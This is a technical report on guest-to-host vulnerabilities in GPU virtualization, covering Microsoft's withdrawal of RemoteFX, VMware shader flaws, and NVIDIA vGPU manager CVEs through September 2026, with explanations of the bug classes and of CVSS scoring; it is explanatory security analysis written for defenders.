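| CVE-2019-5684, CVE-2019-5685 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | VMware Workstation 15 | Memory corruption, with code execution possible |
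| CVE-2020-1036, CVE-2020-1040, CVE-2020-1041 | Intel shader compiler | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | Two out-of-bounds writes and a corrupted pointer |
| CVE-2020-6100, CVE-2020-6102 | AMD Direct3D 11 driver | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | Out-of-bounds writes in a host process |
| CVE-2020-5981 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | Five flaws, with code execution possible |
| CVE-2022-28181, CVE-2022-28182 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | Four memory-corruption flaws |
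| CVE-2022-34671 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | Three memory-corruption flaws |
| CVE-2024-0118 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | Hyper-V with RemoteFX | An out-of-bounds read |

### Microsoft withdraws the feature

Microsoft published six CVEs for RemoteFX on July 14, 2020: CVE-2020-1032, CVE-2020-1036, and CVE-2020-1040 through CVE-2020-1043. Talos released its Intel and AMD reports the same day. It had notified the vendor of CVE-2020-1040 in January. Microsoft's *Hyper-V RemoteFX vGPU Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020) covers CVE-2020-1032, which is also credited to Bania. RemoteFX failed to validate a guest's input properly, so a program in the guest could attack "certain third-party video drivers" and make the host execute arbitrary code. Microsoft did not name the drivers.

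The July update disabled RemoteFX vGPU rather than patching it. Microsoft (2020) warned in its notes for one of the Windows 10 updates that virtual machines configured to use the feature would no longer start. Customers who depended on it could re-enable it until the updates of April 13, 2021, which removed it completely under the timeline in Microsoft's *KB4570006*.

Microsoft said it did not fix the flaws because they were "architectural in nature" and because it had already dropped the feature from newer versions of Windows, starting with Windows 10 version 1809 and Windows Server 2019. It had announced in October 2019 that it was ending development. Microsoft recommended switching to Discrete Device Assignment, Hyper-V's form of passthrough, introduced in Windows Server 2016. Customers on Server 2012 R2 or older could not use this replacement, and Microsoft advised them not to use RemoteFX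 at all.

Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time and rated exploitation "less likely". That rating may have been too optimistic for at least one of the six flaws. According to stack.watch's *CVE-2020-1040* (2020), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists CVE-2020-1040 as a known exploited vulnerability, a listing that requires evidence of real attacks. The list doesn't describe those attacks, so it is unclear who the victims were or whether anyone took over a whole host.

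### VMware kept forwarding and patched the flaws

VMware's virtual graphics device also accepts shaders from a guest, and a host process, vmware-vmx.exe, handles them using the host's graphics driver. Cisco Talos reported two NVIDIA driver flaws in 2018 that a VMware guest could trigger. One let a shader make a driver function call itself repeatedly until the host process ran out of stack memory and crashed. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in driver version 391.35.

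VMware's own code had flaws too. Cisco Talos' *VMware Workstation 14 Shader Functionality Denial Of Service* (2018) describes a shader that crashed the host process through a bad memory read (CVE-2018-6965). In 2019 Talos found that a malformed shader could crash vmware-vmx.exe through an out-of-bounds write in VMware's software (CVE-2019-5521). On a machine with an NVIDIA card, a second flaw in NVIDIA's driver (CVE-2019-5684) could turn that crash into code execution and an escape from the virtual machine. Talos tested the NVIDIA flaws with a Windows 10 guest in VMware Workstation 15 and a Quadro K620 workstation card.

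VMware and NVIDIA patched these flaws, and VMware kept the feature. In June 2020, Cisco Talos (2020) reported another crash, CVE-2020-5965, which was also in NVIDIA's shader handling and reachable from a VMware guest. In *Straight outta VMware*, Sialveras (2018) reverse-engineered the virtual graphics device itself and described techniques for using it in guest-to-host attacks.

Softpedia reported in 2018 that VMware disabled 3D acceleration by default on ESXi, its server hypervisor, but enabled it by default in its desktop products, Workstation and Fusion. A developer who opened an untrusted virtual machine on a laptop was therefore more likely to be exposed than the operator of a server without virtual desktops.

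### Could Microsoft have repaired RemoteFX?

The flaws can be called architectural because Microsoft could not fix the code that contained them. RemoteFX passed guests' shaders to three companies' closed-source compilers, and each new driver version could add bugs. Even with the six known CVEs fixed, any guest could have exploited the next bug in those compilers.

Talos's later work supports that prediction, at least for NVIDIA. Munshaw, on the Talos blog, listed five shader flaws in driver version 442.50, all under CVE-2020-5981. Cisco Talos then described four in version 496.76 and three more under CVE-2022-34671. Cisco Talos's *NVIDIA D3D10 Driver Shader Functionality out-of-bounds read vulnerability due to excessive loop* (2024) describes another in version 555.99, in which a number in the shader controlled how many times a loop ran, so the driver could read past the end of its data.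 NVIDIA fixed the flaws as they were reported, but Talos kept finding new ones in the same component, with Bania credited on each report.

For all of these except the 2020 group, Talos explicitly reported running the vulnerable code on a Hyper-V host through RemoteFX. Microsoft had removed the feature by then, so the tests presumably ran on Windows installations without the April 2021 update. Talos justified the tests on the grounds that some older machines might still use RemoteFX, but did not estimate how many. The later findings are therefore good evidence about NVIDIA's driver but weak evidence about the risk to an updated Windows server. Consistent with this, Talos scored the 2024 flaw 7.8 and did not count it as crossing a security boundary, though it had counted the 2020 Intel and AMD flaws as doing so.

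Instead of removing the feature, Microsoft could in principle have filtered shaders before they reached the host's drivers. Web browsers also run shaders from strangers, because web pages can draw 3D graphics through an interface called WebGL. Talos thought that a web page could reach the 2018 flaws only if the browser did not use ANGLE, a Google component that translates the page's graphics calls before they reach the driver. A similar filter on the host would have had to accept every valid shader that a design program might use and reject any that might trigger a bug in one of the three compilers. It would also have added more host code that reads hostile input. VMware's experience is not encouraging, since its own shader handling had bugs and harmful shaders still reached the drivers behind it.

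Microsoft also lost little by removing the feature, since it had already stopped developing it. The removal is therefore stronger evidence that a repair wasn't worth the effort than that a repair was impossible. A company whose main product depended on forwarding graphics commands might have tried to repair the same flaws.

### What customers gave up, and what Windows offers in 2026

Forwarding appealed mainly because the guest did not need to know what GPU the host had. The guest used Microsoft's generic adapter, so an administrator could prepare one virtual desktop and run it on servers with different makers' cards. Microsoft's *Understanding and Evaluating RemoteFX vGPU on Windows Server 2012 R2* (2014) lists support for DirectX versions up to 11.1 and says the host automatically assigned each guest to the next available graphics adapter. Microsoft later added OpenGL 4.4, for engineering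 and design programs, and OpenCL 1.1, for general computing. It did not list CUDA, the NVIDIA interface that most AI software uses, so RemoteFX was of little use for training models.

Passthrough was an expensive substitute for a company with many light users. Windows Server 2025 brought back GPU sharing through partitioning. Microsoft's *Plan for GPU acceleration in Windows Server* compares passthrough and partitioning as the current options for Hyper-V guests and no longer includes RemoteFX. Hyper-V's paravirtualized graphics adapters still forward guest graphics commands to the host, as do newer projects such as virtio-nvgpu.

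GPU partitioning gives each guest a fixed share of a card through SR-IOV. An NVIDIA A40, for example, can support up to 16 partitions (Thomas, 2025, *GPU Partitioning in Windows Server 2025 Hyper-V*). Partitioning works only on selected GPUs, not on consumer cards such as the RTX 5090, and every server in a cluster needs the same GPU model divided into the same number of partitions. Unlike passthrough, however, it supports live migration.

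Passthrough and partitioning are more secure largely because they run the driver's shader compiler inside the guest, where the class of flaws that Talos found can't be used to reach the host.

Microsoft describes SR-IOV as a "hardware-backed security boundary" between the partitions. But Thomas notes that on NVIDIA cards, partitioning requires NVIDIA's vGPU driver on the Windows host. A company that replaces RemoteFX with GPU partitioning on NVIDIA hardware no longer has to trust the host's shader compiler with guests' input, but it has to trust NVIDIA's vGPU software.

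## Flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU plugin from 2020 to May 2026

NVIDIA has repeatedly disclosed guest-to-host vulnerabilities in its vGPU manager since 2020. In a typical case, the vGPU plugin carries out a guest request that contains a false length or exceeds the guest's permissions.

The fullest public account of such flaws is Qian's talk *Another Road Leads to the Host*, given at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2021. Qian, a researcher at the Chinese company Tencent, broke out of a guest and ran code on the host. For most of the other flaws, little is public beyond NVIDIA's one-sentence description. Vulnerability databases in several countries republish that description, so their agreement adds no evidence.

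### How the plugin checks a message

The plugin is closed-source, so Qian worked out its behavior from the compiled program. On KVM, the vGPU manager started a process for each guest and loaded the plugin into it. The plugin accepted RPC messages of up to 4,096 bytes and first copied each one from shared memory into a private buffer, so that the guest couldn't change a value after the plugin had checked it. The first Container Toolkit flaw involved a failure to prevent this kind of change after a check.

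The plugin then checked that the message was longer than its 32-byte header and shorter than 4,096 bytes, that the header contained a fixed four-letter signature, and that the system could parse the message. If the message passed these checks, the plugin called a handler, a function for that type of request.

These general checks can't cover the contents, because each type of message has its own layout. For example, one type reports the guest's driver version as text, with a separate field for its length. Another carries the parameters of a DMA operation. Each handler therefore has to check its own fields, and an attacker can exploit any handler that doesn't.

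### Lengths and indexes that the plugin did not check

In a hypothetical example, a handler has a 128-byte buffer, enough for 16 entries of 8 bytes each. The guest's message contains a count followed by the entries, and the handler copies that many entries without checking that they fit. NVIDIA's own guest driver would never send more than 16, but a malicious guest could send 40. The handler would then write 320 bytes, overrunning the buffer by 192.

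The whole message is only a little over 350 bytes long, so it passes the plugin's general size check. The handler needs a check of its own before it copies anything:

```
if (count > 16)
    return ERROR;
```

The check should compare the number of entries, not the number of bytes. If the handler multiplied the count by 8 in 32-bit arithmetic and compared the result with 128, it would accept a count of 536,870,912, because the product wraps around to zero.

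The harm depends on what lies next to the buffer. On the stack, where a function keeps its local variables, the overrun may reach the address the function will return to, and an attacker who changes that address can redirect the program. On the heap, which holds memory the program requests as it runs, the neighboring data may include pointers that the program will use later.

CVE-2025-23284, from August 2025, was a stack buffer overflow. According to GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, a malicious guest could trigger it, with possible results including code execution. CVE-2024-0146, published in January 2025, may have been similar. NVIDIA described it only as "memory corruption", but assigned it to the standard category for copying into a buffer without checking the size of the input, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-0146 Detail* (2025).

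An unchecked index is a similar flaw to an unchecked length. If a guest asks for entry 40 of a 16-entry table and the handler doesn't reject the request, it reads or writes memory outside the table. This can be more useful to an attacker than an overrun, because a chosen index can skip over the neighboring data and reach a particular target. CVE-2020-5968 was in this category. According to GCVE (2020), NVIDIA wrote that the plugin did not properly restrict operations on a resource "accessed by using an index or pointer".

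In April 2021 NVIDIA disclosed that both the plugin and the guest's kernel driver failed to validate an input length. The entry *cve-2021-1081* (2021) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists vGPU 8, 11 and 12 as affected. Qian reported CVE-2021-1084, another flaw in both components. The two may share code, since they use the same protocol. Updating the guest's driver would not have protected the host, because an attacker can run an old or modified driver.

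The May 2026 bulletin included another out-of-bounds access, CVE-2026-24201, which could lead to data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure (GCVE, 2026). These mistakes may keep appearing partly because of the programming language. Qian found that the plugin uses malloc, the standard C function for requesting memory. C does not check bounds automatically, so programmers have to remember to add the check in every handler.

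### Memory used too early or too late

A length check doesn't catch a program using a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) before initializing it or after freeing the memory it refers to. An uninitialized pointer contains whatever was previously stored in that location, and after the memory is freed, the same address may hold something else.

CVE-2020-5972, published on the same day in June 2020 as the index flaw, was of the first kind. GCVE (2020) describes pointers in the plugin that the code never initialized and might later free. NVIDIA did not explain how this happened. Such bugs often occur when a function hits an error before it sets a pointer, then jumps to clean-up code that frees whatever address the pointer contains. If that was the cause here, a guest could have triggered the flaw with a request designed to fail. NVIDIA expected tampering or denial of service rather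 than code execution.

Another flaw of the same type, CVE-2025-23352, appeared in October 2025 with a longer list of consequences. A malicious guest could make the vGPU manager use an uninitialized pointer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23352* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible results. An uninitialized pointer is most dangerous when an attacker can influence the data left in the pointer's memory. A guest may be able to do this if its earlier requests left data there.

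CVE-2025-33220, from January 2026, was a heap use-after-free, according to GCVE (2026). In this type of flaw, one part of a program releases an object while another part keeps its address. If the program then reuses the memory for data from the guest, the second part treats that data as the old object. The KVM flaw CVE-2026-99312 worked in much the same way, but with a page table instead of an object.

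The May 2026 bulletin added a use after free on the stack, which typically happens when code uses a function's local variable after the function has returned. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the CVE list, lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-24200* (2026). NVIDIA rated the attack as highly complex, meaning that success depends partly on conditions outside the attacker's control. The flaw affected hosts running XenServer, vSphere, Red Hat's KVM, Ubuntu, Windows Server and Azure Local, so the faulty code was probably common to all versions of the product.

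Such bugs can be missed in testing because they may depend on the order of several requests. Each request can be valid on its own, but the bug occurs when one releases a resource that another still needs. A test that sends single malformed requests would be better at finding unchecked lengths.

### Resources the guest was not entitled to

Some flaws do not involve memory corruption. The host software works as written, but it gives the guest access it should not have.

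Tenable's *CVE-2021-1098* (2021) describes how the plugin failed to release some of the resources used by a guest's NVIDIA driver when the guest unloaded the driver and asked for their release. A malicious guest could reuse these resources to perform operations. NVIDIA listed information disclosure, tampering and denial of service as possible results.

CVE-2022-31609, from August 2022, was a flaw in the plugin that let a guest allocate resources it was not authorized for, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31609* (2022). NVIDIA described CVE-2024-0077 in almost the same words in March 2024, but added code execution and privilege escalation to the possible results, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0077* (2024).

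The second flaw may have been left over from an incomplete fix for the first. NVIDIA's first patch for the Container Toolkit also left a vulnerability that needed another CVE. But a different handler could equally well have lacked the same permission check, and the one-sentence descriptions of the flaws are too brief to show which explanation is right.

NVIDIA did not name the resources in any of these cases. They could have been GPU memory, connections for submitting work, or entries in a table on the host. The difference matters to tenants because access to another guest's GPU memory could expose its model weights, while an extra connection might only slow the other guests down.

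Rewriting the plugin in a memory-safe language, which checks bounds and prevents the use of freed memory, would stop most of the errors in the previous two groups but not these, because code that handles memory correctly can still grant a request it should refuse. To prevent these errors, the developers have to decide what each guest is allowed to have and test that the plugin enforces those limits.

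### A leaked address and an escape

CVE-2021-1087 let an attacker obtain information from the plugin that could defeat address space layout randomization (ASLR), a defense that makes memory corruption harder to exploit. With ASLR, the operating system loads the parts of a program at random addresses, so an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-1087 (GCVE-0-2021-1087)* (2021) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.5, compared with 7.8 for the unchecked-length flaw that NVIDIA disclosed the same day.

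Such a leak can matter more than its score suggests, because an attacker can combine it with another flaw. Qian found that some handlers wrote a memory address into the message buffer and did not remove it before the plugin replied. In one case, the guest could read an address on the host process's stack. Qian combined this leak with a heap overflow in a handler that copied the guest's data without limiting the amount. The two flaws together let a guest with a modified NVIDIA driver run its own code as root in the vGPU manager's process on the host.

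Several ordinary defenses were weak or missing. The manager's main program disabled address randomization for itself. It also created each guest's process by copying itself, so the memory layout was almost the same every time. Code could run from the stack, which modern systems normally forbid, and Qian did not know why. Stricter settings would have made the escape harder even with the bugs unfixed. Qian examined software from early 2021, and NVIDIA may have hardened it since.

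Qian reported the flaws in February 2021, and NVIDIA fixed them that April. Qian advised operators to install updates promptly, restrict the manager with a firewall, monitor the host for intrusions, and investigate strange crashes. Failed attempts at memory corruption often crash the program they target, so a plugin crash like the one on VMware that Broadcom treats as a reliability problem may also deserve a security check. Qian also suggested disabling a vulnerable function until it is patched, if guests rarely need it.

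### Denial of service on a shared card

When several guests share a GPU, a crash can affect more than the guest that caused it, depending on what fails. If the process that serves one guest crashes, an attacker may have only shut down their own virtual machine. But if the host's kernel driver or the GPU itself hangs, every guest on the card loses its work, and possibly every guest on the server does too.

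GCVE (2024) covers CVE-2024-0094, in which an untrusted guest could exploit poor control over how often it interacted with the host. A guest could presumably overload the host with individually valid requests, so the host needed to limit their rate, since checking their contents would not have helped.

CVE-2025-23285, from August 2025, let guests access "global resources" because of incorrect permissions. GCVE (2025) lists denial of service as the only result. "Global" suggests resources that all guests on the card or host depend on, in which case one guest could have disrupted the others, but NVIDIA did not confirm this.

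A third case, CVE-2026-24197, was in NVIDIA's Linux display driver rather than the plugin, but it also affected vGPU manager releases. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) describes an insecure default setting for routing memory traffic in MIG partition management. With this setting, changing the partitions could corrupt data or cause a hang. NVIDIA marked the effects as extending beyond the vulnerable component, which it had not done for CVE-2026-24200, the other 2026 flaw with a full official record.

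The MIG flaw shows that hardware isolation can fail if the driver configures the partitions incorrectly, even if the partitions themselves are sound. On a typical cloud the operator controls the partitions, so a tenant might have had to wait for the operator to change them. NVIDIA's score reflects only the loss of availability, but silent data corruption could harm a customer more than a hang, since a long training run might continue for days on bad data.

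### Who found the flaws

NVIDIA credits Qian with CVE-2021-1082, an out-of-bounds flaw fixed in April 2021, and with two more from the same year, CVE-2021-1099 and CVE-2021-1100. Qian had mentioned another vulnerability, found by automated testing with malformed input, that NVIDIA planned to fix at the end of July. It may be CVE-2021-1099 or CVE-2021-1100.

NVIDIA credits Giovanni Di Santi, Andrea Di Dio and Cristiano Giuffrida of the Dutch university VU Amsterdam with finding the uninitialized pointer flaw published in October 2025. It names no finder for the ten other flaws in the table below that it published from 2022 on. The finders may have wanted to stay anonymous, or NVIDIA's own staff may have found some of the flaws. Internal discovery alone would not explain the missing names, though, because NVIDIA credits its internal security teams with finding dozens of other flaws.

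Independent researchers face practical obstacles to studying the plugin. It is closed-source, vGPU runs only on certain data-center and high-end workstation cards, and Qian had to get the installers through NVIDIA's portal for business customers. NVIDIA's credits for 2026 include dozens of outside researchers, which suggests that its other products get far more scrutiny. A year with few reported flaws in the plugin could therefore mean that few people were looking for them.

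### What the published data leave out

| Published | CVE | Flaw | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | CVE-2020-5968 | Unchecked index or pointer | Code execution |
| June 2020 | CVE-2020-5972 | Uninitialized pointer, later freed | Tampering, denial of service |
| April 2021 | CVE-2021-1081 | Unchecked input length | Disclosure, tampering, denial of service |
| April 2021 | CVE-2021-1082, CVE-2021-1084 | Out-of-bounds access | Qian demonstrated code execution with an overflow |
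| April 2021 | CVE-2021-1087 | Leaked memory address | Bypass of address randomization |
| July 2021 | CVE-2021-1098 | Resources not released | Disclosure, tampering, denial of service |
| August 2022 | CVE-2022-31609 | Unauthorized allocation | Disclosure, loss of integrity, denial of service |
| March 2024 | CVE-2024-0077 | Unauthorized allocation | Code execution |
| June 2024 | CVE-2024-0094 | Poor limit on interactions | Denial of service |
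| January 2025 | CVE-2024-0146 | Copy without a size check | Code execution |
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23284 | Stack overflow | Code execution |
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23285 | Access to global resources | Denial of service |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23352 | Uninitialized pointer | Code execution |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33220 | Use after free on the heap | Code execution |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24197 | Insecure MIG default, in the display driver | Denial of service |
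| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24200 | Use after free on the stack | Code execution |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24201 | Out-of-bounds access | Disclosure, tampering, denial of service |

The table lists some of the known flaws. For flaws that could allow code execution, it omits lesser effects. Except for Qian's demonstration, the last column shows what NVIDIA thought an attacker might achieve. Most of the entries have no public working attack.

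NVIDIA's descriptions have also become less specific about where each flaw is. Through March 2024, the descriptions covered here usually name the vGPU plugin. From June 2024 on, they name only the vGPU manager as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether a recent memory error gives an attacker control of a process on the server, the host's kernel or a task on the GPU. The descriptions of CVE-2026-24200 and CVE-2026-24201 refer to "an attacker" instead of "a malicious guest", so it is unclear whether an attack could start inside a virtual machine.

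There is little evidence about real attacks. The US agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" for several of these flaws, but it did so soon after publication (three days later for CVE-2025-23284 and the same day for CVE-2026-24200). Those entries show only that CISA knew of no exploitation at the time.

#### Why yearly counts mislead

Yearly counts of vGPU flaws depend on how the databases label the product. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) filed the 2020 flaws under "virtual_gpu_manager" but CVE-2022-31609 under "virtual_gpu". GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-0077* (2024), a copy of the NVD record for CVE-2024-0077, has an empty product table. NVIDIA assigned CVE-2025-23284 to "GPU Display Drivers". China's national database describes CVE-2025-23285 as an unspecified flaw in the display driver and does not mention virtualization.

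These differences probably explain why one public tracker shows no flaws in the vGPU manager for 2022 through 2024, although at least three in the table date from those years. A chart based on that tracker would show an increase after 2024, but much of it would come from how flaws were labeled. The year in a CVE number is also an unreliable guide, since NVIDIA published CVE-2024-0146 in 2025 and CVE-2025-33220 in 2026.

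#### Conflicting versions and ratings

Some official records give conflicting version numbers. In January 2026 NVIDIA listed vGPU 16.13 as affected by CVE-2025-33220 and matched it with driver 535.274.03. In May it matched 16.13 with driver 535.288.01, the version that fixed the January flaw on ordinary Linux systems. Russia's vulnerability database also lists 16.13 as a fixed version. NVIDIA probably meant 16.12 in the January entry. An operator who had already installed the fix could have read that entry and concluded that the server was still vulnerable.

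A more serious problem is that the record for CVE-2026-24200 lists a version number from vGPU 19 in its row for vGPU 20 on Linux and VMware hosts, and one from vGPU 16 in its row for vGPU 19. The record therefore leaves unclear whether the first release of vGPU 20 was affected on those hosts. In the record for the MIG flaw in the same bulletin, the version numbers match their rows.

Security scanners can repeat such errors. Vulners, a vulnerability search service, reproduces the code that Nessus, a widely used scanner, uses to check for the May 2026 flaws. The check relies only on the software's reported version number and does not test for the flaws. If an operator had disabled a vulnerable function, as Qian suggested, a check of this kind would still report the server as vulnerable.

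Outside severity ratings can also conflict. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026), dated May 19, rated all 15 flaws in the May bulletin low. The United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council, in an advisory published by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, rated several of them high, including CVE-2026-24200. The official CVE records for the vGPU manager flaws appeared on May 26, a week after the bulletin, so an operator who relied on them alone would have learned of the fixes late.

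## NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin and flaws in host kernel code and GPU firmware

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin covering 114 vulnerabilities, about eight times as many as its May bulletin on the same products. Sixteen were in vGPU software, and NVIDIA named a guest as the possible attacker for six of those. Ten of the 16 were in host kernel code, and three were in GPU firmware.

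### What the 114 flaws include

NVIDIA rated one flaw critical, 76 high and 37 medium, according to WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the ordinary GPU display driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 63 of those as high and 35 as medium, which leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium flaws for vGPU.

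The bulletin covers 114 flaws in total, but no single card has all of them. For example, Volta and older chips have no GSP, so a flaw in GSP firmware can't affect them. WinFuture and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) both treated the bulletin as news for owners of old gaming cards, describing an update that fixes 114 flaws for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. NVIDIA ended regular support for those chips in October 2025 but plans security fixes until October 2028.

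The division into 98 and 16 also understates how many flaws matter to a vGPU host, because the vGPU manager includes a kernel driver that apparently shares code with the display driver. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, the official record of a display driver flaw from May, lists releases of the vGPU manager among the affected products. Stack.watch's tracker page *NVIDIA Virtual Gpu Manager* lists 50 flaws from September 30, and 34 of their descriptions mention only the display driver. Tenants usually can't reach such a flaw directly because they have no account on the host, but an attacker who had already taken over the vGPU plugin could.

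The table sorts the 16 vGPU flaws by where NVIDIA located them, using the descriptions that stack.watch reproduces.

| Location | CVE-2026- | Flaw | Who could attack, in NVIDIA's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU plugin | 47496, 47503 | Out-of-bounds write | Guest VM user |
| Kernel | 47493 | Missing authorization | Guest |
| Kernel | 47499 | Out-of-bounds read | Guest |
| Kernel | 47495 | Out-of-bounds write | User |
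| Kernel | 47519, 47520, 47521, 47536, 47544 | Out-of-bounds read | Attacker |
| Kernel | 47541 | Out-of-bounds write | Attacker |
| Kernel | 47539 | Wrong numeric conversion | Attacker |
| GSP firmware | 47498 | Out-of-bounds write | Guest VM user |
| GSP firmware | 47497 | Race on a shared buffer | Guest VM user |
| Firmware | 47535 | Out-of-bounds read | Attacker |
| Not stated | 47574 | Incorrect resource transfer | Attacker |

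### The plugin and a list of performance states

A GPU has several performance states, which are preset combinations of clock speed and power use. In CVE-2026-47503, a guest sends an RPC message with an invalid size for a list of these states, and the plugin writes outside the memory it set aside. NVIDIA has disclosed similar mistakes with unchecked lengths since 2021.

The description names the field that the plugin failed to check, which NVIDIA's older one-sentence descriptions rarely did. With this detail, outsiders can more easily confirm that a patch works, but an attacker with a copy of the old plugin also knows where to look.

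CVE-2026-47496 is another out-of-bounds write that a guest can trigger with an RPC message. It is the only one of the 16 for which NVIDIA did not list code execution as a possible result.

### Flaws in the host kernel

A guest's values can reach the host's kernel driver indirectly, because the plugin turns many of the guest's messages into requests to the driver. If the plugin checks that a message is well formed but passes on a number that the driver misuses, the guest can trigger a kernel flaw even though the plugin worked as designed. CVE-2026-47499, an out-of-bounds read that a guest could cause in kernel code on Windows and Linux hosts, may work this way.

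Such a flaw is more serious than a similar one in the plugin, because any limits the operator has placed on the plugin's process don't apply to code in the host's kernel.

NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result of an out-of-bounds read. Such a read normally leaks data, but it can lead to code execution if the driver acts on the value it has read. Suppose the driver keeps a table of 16 pointers and a guest asks for entry 40. The driver reads whatever lies beyond the table and treats it as a pointer. If the guest can influence that memory, it can choose the address that the driver uses next. However, NVIDIA gives the same five possible results for 15 of the 16 flaws, so the list may be standard wording rather than a judgment about each bug.

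CVE-2026-47539 involves an incorrect conversion between numeric types. In a hypothetical example, a guest supplies a length of 4,294,967,312 in a 64-bit field. The driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the value becomes 16. A check that allows up to 16 bytes passes, but if a later line uses the original 64-bit value, the driver tries to copy more than 4 gigabytes.

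CVE-2026-47493 is different because NVIDIA's description doesn't mention a memory error. The GPU kernel driver let a guest access "privileged host GPU resources" without authorization. Earlier plugin flaws also gave guests resources they were not entitled to, and this appears to be the same type of failure in the kernel driver. NVIDIA didn't identify the resources in those cases or in this one.

The descriptions of most of the kernel flaws refer only to "an attacker" or "a user", which could mean someone in a guest or someone with an account on the host. If only host users can trigger a flaw, a malicious tenant would mainly use it as a second step, after taking over the plugin with something like CVE-2026-47503, to escape the limits on the plugin's process. These flaws therefore matter more to an operator who has carefully confined the plugin than their descriptions suggest.

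### Flaws in GPU firmware

CVE-2026-47498 was in the GSP plugin, the part of the vGPU plugin that runs on the GPU's management processor. A guest could send a crafted RPC message that made the GSP plugin write out of bounds. The Linux patches by the NVIDIA engineer Zhi Wang had already suggested that firmware on newer GPUs reads guests' messages, and NVIDIA's description of the flaw confirms this. It also shows that the firmware's message handling has had the same kind of bug as the plugin on the CPU.

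NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result of this flaw but doesn't say whether the code would run only in the GSP task that serves the attacker's own vGPU, in the rest of the firmware, or on the server. NVIDIA describes CVE-2026-47535 even more vaguely, as an out-of-bounds read in "the firmware", presumably the GSP's, and doesn't say how an attacker would reach it.

CVE-2026-47497 was in the GSP's tracing component, which records events so that engineers can find faults or slow operations. A guest could send crafted data through a buffer it shared with the firmware. stack.watch classifies the flaw as a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

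In such a race, a program checks a value and then reads it again when it uses it, and an attacker changes the value in between. With a shared buffer, it could go like this:

1. The guest writes a record into the buffer and gives its length as 64 bytes.
2. The firmware reads the length and confirms that it is no more than 128, the size of its own storage.
3. The guest changes the length in the buffer to 4,000.
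4. The firmware reads the length again to copy the record, and copies 4,000 bytes into a space for 128.

In code, the mistake can be as small as this:

```
if (shared->length <= 128)
    copy(storage, shared->data, shared->length);
```

The check is correct, and a test that sends one bad length at a time would find nothing wrong. The repair is to read the shared value once, into private memory, and use only the private copy:

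```
length = shared->length;
if (length <= 128)
    copy(storage, shared->data, length);
```

Even this version can fail in C, because a compiler may read the shared field twice to save a register. Programmers have to mark the field so that the compiler reads it exactly once.

The interval between steps 2 and 4 may be well under a microsecond, but that is little protection. The guest's code runs on the server's CPU and the firmware runs on the GSP, so they run at the same time. The guest can keep switching the length back and forth while submitting the record thousands of times. If the change comes too early, the firmware rejects the record, and if it comes too late, it copies 64 bytes as usual. Neither outcome necessarily leaves a trace for the operator.

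Qian found in 2021 that the plugin on the CPU copied each RPC message to private memory before checking it, which prevents this race. The tracing component evidently lacked equivalent protection for at least some of its data. Tracing can produce a constant stream of small records, and developers may have avoided copying them all because that would slow it down. They also may not have thought of a diagnostic feature as part of the boundary between tenants. NVIDIA hasn't said which value the guest could change.

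### What "incorrect resource transfer between spheres" means

CVE-2026-47574 was the only flaw in the bulletin that NVIDIA rated critical, and its description is one of the least informative. According to NVIDIA, the flaw is in the vGPU manager for Linux and could let an attacker cause "incorrect resource transfer between spheres".

The phrase comes from MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses. In that list, a sphere is a set of resources and operations that one party controls, and the weakness is moving something from one sphere to another in a way that gives someone unintended control over it. The category is broad enough to include both websites that accept dangerous file uploads and programs that fail to remove secrets from data before passing it on.

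In a vGPU manager, the obvious spheres are the host and each guest. A plausible example is a host that reassigns a block of GPU memory from one guest to another without removing the first guest's access. Both guests could then read and write the same memory. A mistake that gave a guest a host resource would also fit.

"Transfer" in the description doesn't necessarily refer to live migration, although that feature does move a guest's resources between servers. NVIDIA didn't say whether the faulty code was in the plugin, the kernel or the firmware, or whether the attack starts in a guest. The flaw's score is the strongest public evidence that it crosses a boundary between tenants, or between a tenant and the host.

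### Why the score is 9.9 in one place and 7.8 in another

WinFuture and HardverFokusz both give CVE-2026-47574 a CVSS score of 9.9, while stack.watch gives it and 13 other vGPU flaws a score of 7.8. None of the three sources gives the vector, the full set of ratings used to calculate a CVSS score, but the formula limits what those ratings could have been.

CVSS 3.1, the version NVIDIA uses, combines an impact subscore and an exploitability subscore. Impact measures the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Exploitability depends on where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user other than the attacker has to take part. A separate rating, scope, records whether the damage extends beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component.

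A high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56. If all three are high, the formula first combines them:

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

With scope unchanged, impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. With scope changed, it is slightly higher:

7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

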